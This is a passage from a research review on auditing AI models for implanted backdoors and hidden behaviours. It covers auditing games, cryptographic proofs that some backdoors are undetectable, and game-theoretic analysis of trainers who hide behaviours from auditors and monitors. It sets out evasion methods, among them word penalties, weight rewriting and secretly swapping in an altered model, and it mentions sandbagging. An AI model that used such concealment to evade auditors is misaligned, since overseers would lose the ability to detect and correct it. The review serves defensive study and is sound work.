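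*Differential auditing* makes the auditors' task easier by giving them two nearly identical models and telling them that one has an undesired behavior. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti et al., 2025) reports six rounds of a game based on this setup. In the first, one image classifier in each pair had a backdoor that made it label pictures with a red triangle as trucks. The auditors slightly altered ordinary pictures to cause errors and compared how the two classifiers reacted. This method identified the backdoored classifier in 82% of pairs, and in all of them after a hint led the auditors to focus on trucks, but it never reconstructed the triangle.

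Other methods did little better than guessing. Comparing internal features gave the correct answer for 9 of 15 pairs, and comparing the pixels that influenced each classifier gave the correct answer for 11. Coin flips would get 11 or more right about 6% of the time.

The language-model rounds were less conclusive. Auditors recovered one chatbot's secret instructions by prompting it to write in an imaginary private notebook. They failed to discover that a model had learned to promise cures for incurable diseases. Even after a hint to ask for stories about cancer patients, they noticed only that its stories tended to end happily. In another round, a model given prompts related to the hidden subject made up companies named after the detergent brand it was promoting. Balappanawar and colleagues conclude that auditors of language models need some hint about where to look.

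Without a hint, an auditor comparing two models may find the wrong difference. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an agent questioned a base model and a version trained to assume that every user is a woman. Over 50 runs, the agent found several differences that seemed real, such as shorter answers with less formatting, but it never found the secret assumption. The researchers attribute this to the training, which changed the model in more noticeable ways than they intended. An auditor could correctly report that someone had altered this model without discovering why.

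### From test models to real ones

These audits are easier than real ones in some ways. AuditBench's trainers penalized confessions but did not train against autoencoders or weight comparisons, and the rules of the sandbagging game prohibited training against detectors that read activations. Where such tools succeeded, the trainers had not directly tried to defeat them. In tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues, penalizing a few telltale words defeated two comparison methods, so a trainer who prepares for the auditor's actual tools would probably hide a behavior better than AuditBench's results suggest.

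The trainers also implanted the behaviors narrowly, which tends to leave clearer traces than broad training does. Each document-trained model in AuditBench learned from 40,000 documents about one behavior, and half the conversations used to train the other models demonstrated the implanted behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and don't know which of their four training combinations best represents future models, so neither the 51.3% nor the 22.2% is a forecast for those models.

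Real audits could be easier in other respects. A model with an unintended fault may reason about it openly, whereas the sandbaggers had learned to underperform without any written reasoning. A developer auditing its own model also has the training data, which the winning teams in the first game depended on.

AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has an implanted behavior and nine of the agent's ten guesses can be wrong without penalty. The original Llama model also has faults of its own, so the benchmark can mark an agent wrong for reporting a real problem that nobody implanted.

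*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for a suspected behavior that trains a model on obvious examples of it while updating only a small share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behavior in some contexts should learn to show it everywhere more easily than a model that has to learn it from scratch. The auditor has to suspect the right behavior but doesn't need to know its trigger. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from their base model, though the researchers had selected models that showed their behavior clearly.

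They then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Earlier researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that cause this. Updating 5% of the trainable weights produced 64% of the effect of updating them all. For two behaviors the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the same restricted training had no effect.

Developers normally train models to avoid outbursts and drug recommendations, which could make both harder to teach and so confound this comparison. A test on Gemma 3, which tends to express distress in long conversations, avoids this problem by comparing distress with two behaviors that developers have no reason to train against: answering in Greek and filling answers with references to birds. The model needed fewer weights to learn to express distress than to learn either of the others. Kane and colleagues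 have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

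## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

The auditors who lost the sandbagging game might have won with a better method or more time, but a proof that a backdoor is undetectable rules out every possible method, including those not yet invented. Cryptographers have published such proofs since 2022. Each applies to particular models and a particular kind of backdoor, and most rest on unproved assumptions about which problems computers can't solve quickly.

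### Two meanings of undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, compare two ways of making a model. An honest trainer runs a standard training algorithm. A dishonest trainer runs a different one, which returns a model and a secret *backdoor key*, the information someone needs to use the backdoor. The auditor receives one model and has to guess which algorithm made it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test A that runs in polynomial time,

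| Pr[A flags a backdoored model] − Pr[A flags an honest model] | is negligible.

The left side is the auditor's advantage, ignoring its sign. A test runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, which measures the size of the problem. A quantity is *negligible* if it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every fixed c. The definition therefore describes what happens as n grows, but gives no figure for any particular network.

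This kind of undetectability is *computational*, meaning that backdoored and honest models may differ, but finding the difference takes too long. *Statistical* undetectability is stronger. It requires the total variation distance between the distributions of backdoored and honest models to shrink toward zero, so that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely do better than guessing.

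Both kinds depend on the auditor's access. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) specifies that white-box access includes the training data as well as the weights.

### Black-box access: a backdoor for any model

The first theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues requires only the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, though nobody has proved it. If they do, a dishonest trainer can give any model a backdoor that no efficient black-box test detects. Anyone with the backdoor's key can change any input slightly and get whatever output they want. For example, a contractor that trains a loan classifier for a bank could sell applicants a tiny change to the requested amount that guarantees approval.

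The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model behaves differently from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so an auditor who found such an input would have forged a signature. Unlike the rare triggers discussed earlier, which escape an auditor who samples queries at random, this backdoor also escapes one who chooses every query carefully.

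The signature-based backdoor also defeats trigger inversion, because reading the weights doesn't help anyone forge a signature. But an auditor with the weights may notice that the model contains a signature check, since the theorem doesn't guarantee that the check is hidden. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limitation in an earlier backdoor for language models. No efficient auditor can activate that backdoor, even with the weights, but it is not fully undetectable to someone who has them.

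Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a trainer can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent never changes it. A customer's further training would then leave the backdoor intact, but an auditor who tried to fine-tune the network would soon notice that it never learns anything.

### White-box access: random weights with a secret pattern

The second theorem covers *random Fourier features*, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. The trainer draws the first layer's weights at random, keeps them fixed and trains only the output weights. If certain lattice problems are hard to solve, a trainer can plant a backdoor in such a network that no efficient test can detect, even with access to all the weights and the training data.

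The key holder can reverse the classification of any input by changing a few of its numbers. For an input of d numbers, about d^ε changes are enough, where the trainer can choose any ε above zero. With 10,000 numbers and ε = 1/4, that is roughly ten changes, ignoring constants.

A *lattice* is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the hard problems involve finding its shortest vectors, or estimating their length, from an unhelpful description of the grid. The trainer runs the unmodified algorithm on unmodified data and replaces only the algorithm's random numbers. The replacements look like ordinary noise, but a weighted sum of each unit's random numbers, with secret multipliers as the weights, always falls close to a whole number. An auditor who knew the multipliers would see this pattern immediately, but without them, telling the replacements from real noise is as hard as solving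 the lattice problems.

Image analysts repeatedly found a statistic that forgers had failed to match. Such a statistic also exists here, but no efficient auditor can find it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar theorem for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. The theorem assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve *planted clique*, the problem of finding a group of mutual acquaintances that someone has hidden in a large random social network.

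The lattice-based backdoor has two weaknesses. First, anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the two and apply the difference to other inputs. Second, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that people without the key can efficiently find stronger attacks on the same network than the key provides, so the trainer's secret, though undetectable, gives no exclusive power over the network.

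The white-box theorems also cover few real models. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) note that the theorems apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. The paper extends computational undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers. Eggen and colleagues also work with modern classifiers and report that their backdoors withstood several defenses.

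### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) proves a white-box theorem for networks in general by changing what counts as honest training. The honest developer trains a network by any method and then *obfuscates* it, which means rewriting it into an unreadable form that computes nearly the same function. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. If one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist, a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test detects in the obfuscated network. The key holder can again choose the output by slightly changing the input, and seeing examples of changed inputs doesn't help anyone else produce new ones.

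*Indistinguishability obfuscation*, the strong form, guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions. This isn't quite enough to hide a backdoor, because a backdoored network gives different outputs from the clean one on some inputs.

The proof uses an intermediate network, which is the clean network plus a check that no input can pass. This check never changes the outputs, so obfuscation hides it. The backdoored network instead has a check that some input can pass. If it is hard to tell the two kinds of check apart, no efficient auditor can distinguish the backdoored network from the intermediate one, or therefore from the clean one. One-way functions make it possible to build such checks.

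The attack on ordinary networks hides its signal in tiny numerical changes, which can't be made to text. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker has a steganographic method for hiding the signal in text.

Bogdanov and colleagues consider indistinguishability obfuscation far from practical. The theorem also doesn't protect a trainer whose competitors publish ordinary weights, because an auditor can then reject a model for being obfuscated.

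### Undetectable even with unlimited computing power

The theorem that Bogdanov and colleagues prove covers deep networks, and it limits auditors however much computing power they have. The networks have to meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number m.
- The later layers can learn freely as long as they neither shrink nor stretch differences too much.
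- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

The total variation distance between backdoored and honest models, with all weights visible, is then at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses a million numbers into 100, this bound is about 0.01. At a 5% false alarm rate, even the best possible test would then catch only about 6% of backdoored models.

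This backdoor does much less than the earlier ones. For any input, the key holder can produce a different input that gets almost exactly the same output from the network. In a system that compares pictures by their network outputs, two different pictures could then pass as a match. But the key holder can't choose an arbitrary output, and the network has no hidden goal.

The trainer can hide this backdoor so well because honestly trained networks contain such pairs too. Compression maps many possible inputs to a few output numbers, so near-collisions are plentiful, and their number varies little from one random matrix to another. A trainer who generates a matrix together with a key is slightly more likely to get a matrix with more possible keys. Suppose half of all matrices have 1,010 possible keys and the other half have 990. The trainer then gets the first kind 50.5% of the time instead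 of 50%, which is a total variation distance of 0.005.

The backdoored network is different mainly because its trainer knows a key. The lattice assumption is needed only to show that nobody else can find a comparable pair. If the assumption failed, the backdoor would still be undetectable, but other people might be able to find such a pair too.

A behavior that honest models never show can't be hidden this well. Suppose every backdoored model insults the user on some input and no honest model ever does. An auditor with unlimited computing power could tell the two groups apart perfectly by trying every input. This may not limit backdoors in large language models much, since some strange prompt can probably get almost any short reply from an honest model.

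Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on a network that processes pictures of clothing and whose first layer compresses 784 pixels into 256 numbers. This makes √(m/n) 0.57, so the theorem guarantees very little at this size. The network outputs numerical descriptions of the pictures instead of classifying them, because a classifier's final layers would compress the data again and probably violate the second condition.

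Bogdanov and colleagues also tested single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted pair's outputs were at least a hundred million times closer together than those of the closest pair found by three search algorithms. But pairs this close almost never exist by chance in layers of that size, so the theorem no longer applied, and an auditor with unlimited time could have found the planted one. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could find it. A standard check that the weights follow a bell curve found nothing unusual, but it examines only a first-order statistic, the kind that JPEG erasers could match early on.

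### The assumptions after the discoveries of 2026

AI systems made several cryptographic discoveries in 2026 that could have undermined these proofs. In November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm exploits the algebraic structure that many cryptographic systems add to their lattices for efficiency. It takes roughly n^(log n) steps, far fewer than researchers had thought necessary.

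The lattice theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues assumes that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers, so a quantum algorithm that solved them efficiently could undermine the proof before anyone had a machine able to run it. But the theorem uses arbitrary lattices, which need not have any special structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack of any kind on unstructured lattices. The assumption therefore still stands, and other results in Anthropic's release strengthened the case for relying on unstructured lattices.

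Anthropic and OpenAI also refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation followed within a month. The theorems about undetectable backdoors generally need only the weaker assumption that certain problems take more than polynomial time. An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps is faster than exponential, yet it still needs 2^100 steps at n = 10,000. CIRG mentions new attacks on structured lattices that build on the refutation, but describes them as only slightly faster than exponential.

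Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The black-box theorem still holds because it requires only one secure signature scheme, and one can be built from any one-way function.

The obfuscation theorem rests on less certain assumptions. The main construction of indistinguishability obfuscation, from 2021, combines four assumptions. A large quantum computer could break one of them, which concerns a type of group usually built from elliptic curves. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the systems. If the weaknesses affect these groups, the 2021 construction might fail, though another could replace it.

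### Preventing or removing a backdoor without detecting it

The white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues both require the trainer to control the random numbers. Inspecting the numbers afterward is not enough, because altered ones look random too. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the numbers, that the trainer could prove it generated them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. The trainer would also have to prove that it followed the agreed algorithm, which takes considerably more work than the training itself.

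These safeguards suit a customer who only rents computing power. They are much harder to apply when the trainer also contributes expertise and chooses the data or method. If the data is poisoned, a perfect training record shows only that the trainer used it as described.

A user can also weaken a backdoor while running the model. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a defense that averages the model's answers over many copies of an input, each with random noise added. If the noise is much larger than the change the key holder makes, the original and changed inputs get nearly the same answer. The average stays accurate only if the correct answers vary smoothly, and more noise makes it less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a backdoor that uses larger changes.

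In 2024, Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan described another approach in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, which works when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule. Suppose the rule is linear, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. To get the answer for x, a user picks a random r, queries the model on x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If x contains a trigger, the random shift masks it. If the model errs on 1% of random queries, the difference is right at least 98% of the time, and the median of several attempts is almost always right.

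The user never learns whether the model had a backdoor. The 2024 work covers linear rules, polynomial rules, and another class of functions with a strong repeating pattern. Nobody knows a comparable rule for a chatbot's correct answers, so this method can't yet remove backdoors from a language model.

### When a defender can recognize the trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, also from 2024, by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, studies a different defense as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker receives a function and a randomly chosen trigger, and changes the function's output on the trigger while leaving it the same almost everywhere else. The defender then sees the altered function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

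The defender can win if functions of that kind are easy to learn from examples. The defender learns a copy of the suspect function from random inputs, which almost never include the trigger, and then compares their outputs on the input in question. This approach resembles Haselhorst and colleagues' use of an activation-matched copy.

With unlimited computing power, whether a class of functions can be defended depends essentially on its *VC dimension*, a measure of how many different patterns the class can fit. With realistic computing power, a class that is easy to learn can be defended, but easy learning isn't required. Decision trees, for instance, are easier to defend than to learn. If indistinguishability obfuscation exists, however, no efficient defender can protect programs in general. The assumption that the trigger is random also favors the defender, since a real attacker can choose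 one that suits the attack.

In 2024, Pichler and colleagues proved a limit on backdoor detection that doesn't depend on cryptography. They treat detection as a hypothesis test and show that no detector can work universally without some knowledge of the attacker, except when the data can take very few values. Part of the difficulty is defining a backdoor. A model that mentions whales whenever someone brings up classical music might have a backdoor, or it might have learned the association from ordinary articles about whale song.

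### Fine-tuned models

A universal detector would have to catch every backdoor a trainer could plant, so a single undetectable construction is enough to show that no such detector exists. The theorems provide such constructions, but they do not show how often a trainer using ordinary methods would end up with an undetectable backdoor.

Most of the implanted behaviors in the earlier experiments came from fine-tuning on examples. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to fit the examples, and the behavior loss doesn't penalize changes that are distinguishable from random noise. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoned training data would produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing defenses can find statistical traces of the poisoning. In the tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues, weight differences still revealed the backdoors after the trainers had suppressed the telltale words. Neither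 these results nor any theorem proves that every fine-tuned behavior is detectable.

Fine-tuning also makes a backdoor harder to hide. In a random-feature network, the honest first layer is freshly sampled noise, which can conceal a planted pattern. A backdoor added during fine-tuning must be hidden in the much smaller change from the base model, which model diffing isolates. A trainer could add random noise to the weights to conceal the backdoor, but the noise would look suspicious unless honest developers added it too.

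## Game-theoretic accounts of who has the advantage

A trainer considering hiding a backdoor in random noise has to guess how auditors will treat noisy models, while auditors have to guess which trainers will send them such models. Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on each other in this way. It can show how each side should act on detection rates and how much it matters who moves last, but the rates themselves have to come from experiments.

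### Players, payoffs and order of moves

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, their payoffs for every combination of strategies, and what each player knows when choosing. In an audit, the auditor chooses tests and thresholds, and the trainer chooses how to hide the implanted behavior. In the simplest version, the payoff is the probability of detection, which the auditor tries to raise and the trainer tries to lower. This game is *zero-sum*, because one side's gain is the other's loss.

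In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. This concept suits games in which players choose without seeing each other's choice. In a leader-follower game, also called a *Stackelberg game*, the leader commits to a strategy, expecting the follower to see it and make the best reply. An auditor is the leader when publishing a detector before the trainer starts work, and the follower when inventing a new test for a model released last year.

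Players can also use a *mixed strategy*, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. A leader who commits to a mixed strategy reveals the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) describes such commitments as a generalization of maximin strategies, which give a player the best guaranteed payoff. In a zero-sum game, the leader's best mixed strategy guarantees as much as a Nash equilibrium does, so moving first doesn't hurt the leader if the draw stays secret. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) reviews earlier work in which leaders who commit to mixed strategies keep their advantage even if followers observe those strategies imperfectly.

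### Two detectors with one false alarm budget

Stamm, Lin and Liu (2012), in *Temporal Forensics and Anti-Forensics for Motion Compensated Video*, studied a forger who cuts frames out of a video. Video compression divides frames into groups of, for example, twelve, storing some frames whole and predicting the others from nearby frames. If a forger deletes six frames and saves the video again, the new groups span the boundaries between the old ones, and the prediction error jumps at regular intervals. A detector based on these jumps caught at least 85% of forged videos with a false alarm rate below 5%.

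The forger can smooth out the jumps by altering the *motion vectors*, which record how patches of the picture move between frames. But an analyst can estimate the true motion from the video and compare it with the stored vectors. The forger therefore has to choose an erasure strength from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Stronger erasure removes more of the jumps but makes the vectors more obviously wrong.

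The analyst runs both the trace detector and the erasure detector, and either can flag an authentic video as forged. The total false alarm rate is capped, so the analyst has to divide the allowed rate between them. The payoff is the probability that at least one detector flags a forgery. Because the erasure barely affects how the video looks, the researchers gave picture quality no weight, which made the game zero-sum. The analyst moves first and chooses the division that gives the highest detection rate after the forger's best reply.

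*Digital Multimedia Forensics and Anti-Forensics* (Stamm, 2012) reports that, at equilibrium with a total false alarm rate of 8.3%, the forger erases at a strength of 0.4, the analyst gives the whole false alarm budget to the erasure detector, and the detection rate is 38.9%. Partial erasure is harder to detect than no erasure or full erasure. When the analyst can accept more false alarms, the forger erases less. The forger's best strength is 0.6 or 0.7 at the smallest nonzero budgets, but can be as low as 0.1 at a budget of 13.9%.

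The erasure detector gets the whole false-alarm budget at every level Stamm lists. The trace detector still runs, but its threshold is so strict that it flags none of the innocent videos. Even weak erasure quickly makes the trace detector less effective, but the erasure detector can still catch it. Stamm calls the solution a Nash equilibrium, although in the calculation the forger responds to the analyst's choice. The solution is a Nash equilibrium only if the analyst would keep the same division of the budget after learning the erasure strength.

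With a false-alarm budget of 10% or less, the analyst catches fewer than half of the forgeries, but with 15% or more, the analyst catches at least 85%. These figures come from only 36 videos. The 38.9% detection rate represents 14 detections, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 55%, and the steep rise between the two budgets corresponds to allowing two or three more false alarms.

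An auditor of AI models could similarly combine a test for implanted behaviors with a test for tampering, such as a check for reordered weights. Spending most of the budget on the tampering test makes sense if trainers can easily weaken the behavior test and honest developers' models rarely show similar signs. Stamm's erasure detector was perfect when the compression software searched exhaustively for the best motion vectors. It did worse with a quicker search like those many real programs use, because unaltered videos then contained slightly wrong vectors too.

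### How much a forger has to change

Stamm's equilibrium depends on two particular detectors. Barni and Tondi (2013), in *The Source Identification Game*, instead looked for the best possible test that uses only a sequence's histogram. The analyst sees a sequence of n symbols, such as pixel values, and has to decide whether it came from an innocent source. The forger starts with a sequence from another source and can alter it by a limited average amount per symbol. The analyst tries to miss as few forgeries as possible while keeping the false alarm rate at or below 2^(−λn).

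For long sequences, the best test flags a sequence when

D(H‖P) ≥ λ

where H is its histogram, P is the distribution of innocent symbols, and the KL divergence uses base-2 logarithms. The exact threshold is slightly lower for short sequences. An innocent source produces a particular histogram with divergence D about 2^(−nD) of the time. Any test that flagged histograms much closer to P would therefore raise too many false alarms, so this test flags nearly everything that a permitted test can flag. It is a *dominant* strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the forger does, and the analyst doesn't need to know the forger's source.

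The forger's best reply is to minimize the divergence using only the permitted changes, which is distribution matching under a distortion limit. Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, doubt the practical meaning of Nash equilibria in general, since nothing guarantees that players will reach one. But a rational player with a dominant strategy will use it, and the opponent can plan accordingly.

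Their 2014 work also defines the *security margin*, the amount of change beyond which the analyst can't reliably tell the two sources apart. It equals the *earth mover distance* between the two distributions. If each distribution is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far. If the forger can't change the sequence by that much on average, the analyst can make both error rates fall exponentially as the sequence grows.

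Suppose innocent sequences contain 60% ones and the forger's contain 50%. The forger can match them by changing 10% of all symbols from 0 to 1, so the security margin is 0.1. Flipping a random 10% of the symbols would leave the sequence at 50% ones. A forger who can change only 8% of the symbols reaches 58% ones, and the KL bound used earlier for audits then guarantees no protection from detection after about 2,400 symbols.

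When both sides know the innocent source only from a sample, the forger does better at any fixed λ, but the security margin stays the same. In *Adversarial source identification game with corrupted training* (Barni and Tondi, 2018), the forger can also corrupt part of the sample, and the limit of detection then depends on how much of it is corrupt. An auditor who collects reference models from a public repository runs a similar risk.

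These results assume that symbols are independent and that the analyst looks only at how often each one occurs. Neither assumption holds for photographs, where analysts detected erasure by looking at pairs of coefficients, even though the erasers had matched the histograms. The theorems don't cover models with implanted behaviors, where the natural counterpart to the forger's limit is how much of the behavior the trainer is willing to sacrifice.

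### Reward before detection

In *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026) study a game that continues until the monitor detects the deception. An agent secretly deploys an altered model in place of a reference model and earns a reward for each answer. A monitor reads the answers and shuts the model down when a test shows that they come from a different model. The monitor aims to detect the switch quickly while keeping the total false alarm probability at or below α, however long the test runs.

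The monitor's best test divides each answer's probability under the altered model by its probability under the reference model, multiplies these ratios together, and stops when the product reaches 1/α. If the KL divergence is D nats per answer and α is small, this takes about ln(1/α)/D answers on average. With α at 1% and D at 0.01, it takes about 460 answers.

The agent therefore tries to maximize the average reward per answer divided by the divergence D, and Harris and colleagues prove that the solution is ordinary fine-tuning with a KL penalty. The best penalty weight equals the highest reward the agent can get per nat of divergence, so it can be derived from the game instead of found by trial and error.

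Even then, the agent doesn't match the reference model as closely as possible. By assumption, the agent would lose money on average if it deployed the reference model itself. If the reward rises in proportion to a small shift in the answers and D rises with the square of that shift, the agent's best shift is twice the one it needs to break even.

In experiments on companies that serve open models, the monitor's test detected hidden modifications sooner than simpler tests did. But the theory assumes the monitor knows which altered model to test for, and an auditor usually doesn't. It also assumes the monitor sees the answers that earn the reward. A backdoor benefits its trainer only when someone uses the trigger, so these answers might appear in live traffic but probably not in an audit before release.

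### Two tests against two ways of hiding

The experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues suggest a simple, idealized game for model audits. The auditor has time for either a weight test or an activation test. The trainer can either match a clean model's outputs and activations or rewrite the weights. Each test always detects one form of hiding, always misses the other, and never raises a false alarm.

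| | Trainer matches a clean model | Trainer rewrites the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor uses the weight test | Detected | Missed |
| Auditor uses the activation test | Missed | Detected |

If the auditor announces one test, the trainer chooses the form of hiding that evades it. To avoid this, the auditor can pick a test at random, running the weight test with probability p and the other test otherwise. This detects matching with probability p and rewriting with probability 1 − p. A trainer who knows p will choose whichever is less likely to be detected, so the auditor should set p at one half. By the same reasoning, the trainer should choose each form of hiding half the time, and the detection rate is 50%. The auditor can publish the rule but has to keep secret which test was drawn until the trainer delivers the model.

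Real tests are imperfect and may not be equally good. Suppose the weight test detects 90% of matched models and the activation test detects 60% of rewritten ones. If the auditor runs the weight test with probability p and the activation test otherwise, it should choose p so that 0.9p = 0.6(1 − p). This gives p = 0.4 and a detection rate of 36%. The auditor uses the weaker test more often because relying mainly on the stronger one would catch too few models with rewritten weights.

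An auditor with enough time to run both perfect tests detects every model that uses only one form of hiding. The trainer then has to combine the two forms, and the outcome depends on whether the combination works. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this, but combining their word penalty with reordering would probably defeat the published tests unless the auditor realigned the units first. Matching may also be less complete than the idealized game assumes. After the penalty, an activation test decoded through the Jacobian lens still ranked a whale word 13th in its best layer, although an auditor wouldn't know which layer to read.

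Combining forms of hiding may also weaken the behavior. Suppose it halves the backdoor's value to the trainer and the two tests together still detect it 20% of the time. The trainer can then expect 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of the full value. A single form of hiding is worth 50% against an auditor who runs one test at random, so the trainer has no reason to combine them. If the auditor runs both tests, a single form is worth nothing and combining becomes the better choice. If the trainer is also penalized when caught, combining stops being worthwhile once the penalty exceeds twice the backdoor's full value.

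Running both tests also produces more false alarms. Two independent tests with false alarm rates of 5% each have a combined rate of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. To keep the total at 5%, the auditor has to lower each rate to about 2.5%, which makes both tests less sensitive. Suppose each test detects 80% of the models it is suited to at a 5% false alarm rate, and its scores follow bell curves of equal width. At 2.5%, it detects about 70%. If the trainer has evaded one of the tests, running both still detects about 71% of models, compared with 43% for choosing one test at random. Both figures include chance flags from the evaded test.

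How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Barni and Tondi (2017), in *Threat models and games for adversarial multimedia forensics*, use separate games for investigations and for evidence in court. False alarms matter more in court, where they may lead to a conviction, than in an investigation, where investigators can check them. Stamm suggests tolerating more false alarms from the erasure detector and treating its flags only as a reason to look more closely.

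Better evidence can also reduce false alarms. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes an audit of a model that inserts vulnerabilities when it infers that it is part of a multi-agent system. The auditor reported a hidden policy in all 10 runs on the backdoored model and in 9 of 10 on a clean one, an advantage of only 0.1. It named the correct trigger in 9 of 10 runs on the backdoored model and in none on the clean one, so counting only reports that named the correct trigger raises the advantage to 0.9. The audit compared only one model of each kind, and its samples included outputs from both single-agent and multi-agent settings. An auditor with no idea of the trigger might not have collected both.

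### Secrecy, repeated attempts and later tests

Keeping a test secret helps the auditor only if the trainer's best way of hiding depends on the test. The best way of hiding depends on the test in the two-test game but not in the source identification game, where the analyst's best test is also known. In a later game, Barni and Tondi found an attack that does not depend on the particular sources and is asymptotically the best whatever the defender does, so secrecy gives the defender no lasting protection against it.

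In practice, each side may have only partial information about the other. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *A Framework of Camera Source Identification Bayesian Game*, modeled this for a forger who copies a camera's fingerprint into a picture. The analyst looks for the noise that copying adds and, unlike in the triangle test, doesn't need the photographs the forger may have copied the fingerprint from. The forger has to make the fingerprint convincing without adding too much noise. In simulations, differences in what the two sides knew markedly affected detection.

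A trainer who can submit models for testing may not need to know how the test works. In the two-test game, a trainer who faces the same secret test every time can try matching first and switch to rewriting if it fails. If the auditor instead picks a test at random for each submission, each attempt has a 50% chance of passing, so five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one pass. The auditor can prevent this by limiting submissions or by treating a failed audit as a reason to distrust the trainer's later models.

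Once a trainer releases a model's weights, auditors can keep a copy and test it with methods the trainer couldn't have anticipated. Suppose one new independent test appears each year, and each has a 20% chance of exposing a given backdoor. After ten years, the chance that at least one has exposed it is 89%. But if each test has a 5% false alarm rate, a clean model has a 40% chance of being flagged at least once in those ten years. Lowering each test's false alarm rate to 0.5% keeps that chance just under 5%, but makes each test somewhat less likely to detect a real backdoor. Detecting a backdoor is also of limited use if it has already done its damage. And a company that offers a model only through an online service can replace it before better tests exist.

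Giving auditors the training records makes the trainer's task harder, because both the records and the model must look innocent. Access to the records was decisive for the teams that found the hidden objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) cites research in which models acquired traits from innocuous-looking data, and in which individually harmless training examples produced backdoors. An auditor in these cases could read all the records and see nothing wrong. Auditors also have to trust whoever supplies the records.

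A trainer can also choose a backdoor that is probably easier to hide, such as one with an arbitrary string as its trigger. The average difficulty of hiding the backdoors that researchers happen to test may therefore overstate how hard hiding is for a strategic trainer.

### The case for attackers

A trainer needs only one way past the auditor, can study published tests, and can discard models that fail them. Cryptographic proofs rule out efficient detection for certain backdoor constructions. For ordinary fine-tuned models, the best evidence that the trainer has the advantage comes from Petrowitsch and colleagues, who defeated output and activation tests with one change to training and weight tests with another, while the backdoor kept working.

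Auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs are at a particular disadvantage. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes models trained to be secretly loyal to a specific person or group. This loyalty evaded black-box audits, including tests by the automated program Petri.

Many results that favor defenders also come from tests against attackers who weren't trying to evade the defense. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) presents a method for auditing text classifiers by having them explain their answers. The auditor scores the explanations and uses clean examples to set a separate threshold for each label. The main experiments assume that the attacker doesn't know about the method and hasn't trained the model's explanations to withstand it, so they can't show how well it would work against attackers who do know about it.

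Failures of black-box audits are weak evidence about auditors who also have the weights and the base model. Petrowitsch and colleagues also gave the trainer an unusual advantage, because the penalty covered exactly the words used to score the tests. The theory doesn't guarantee the attacker's success either. In the source identification game, a forger who can't make enough changes eventually loses, even with perfect knowledge of the analyst's test.

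### The case for defenders

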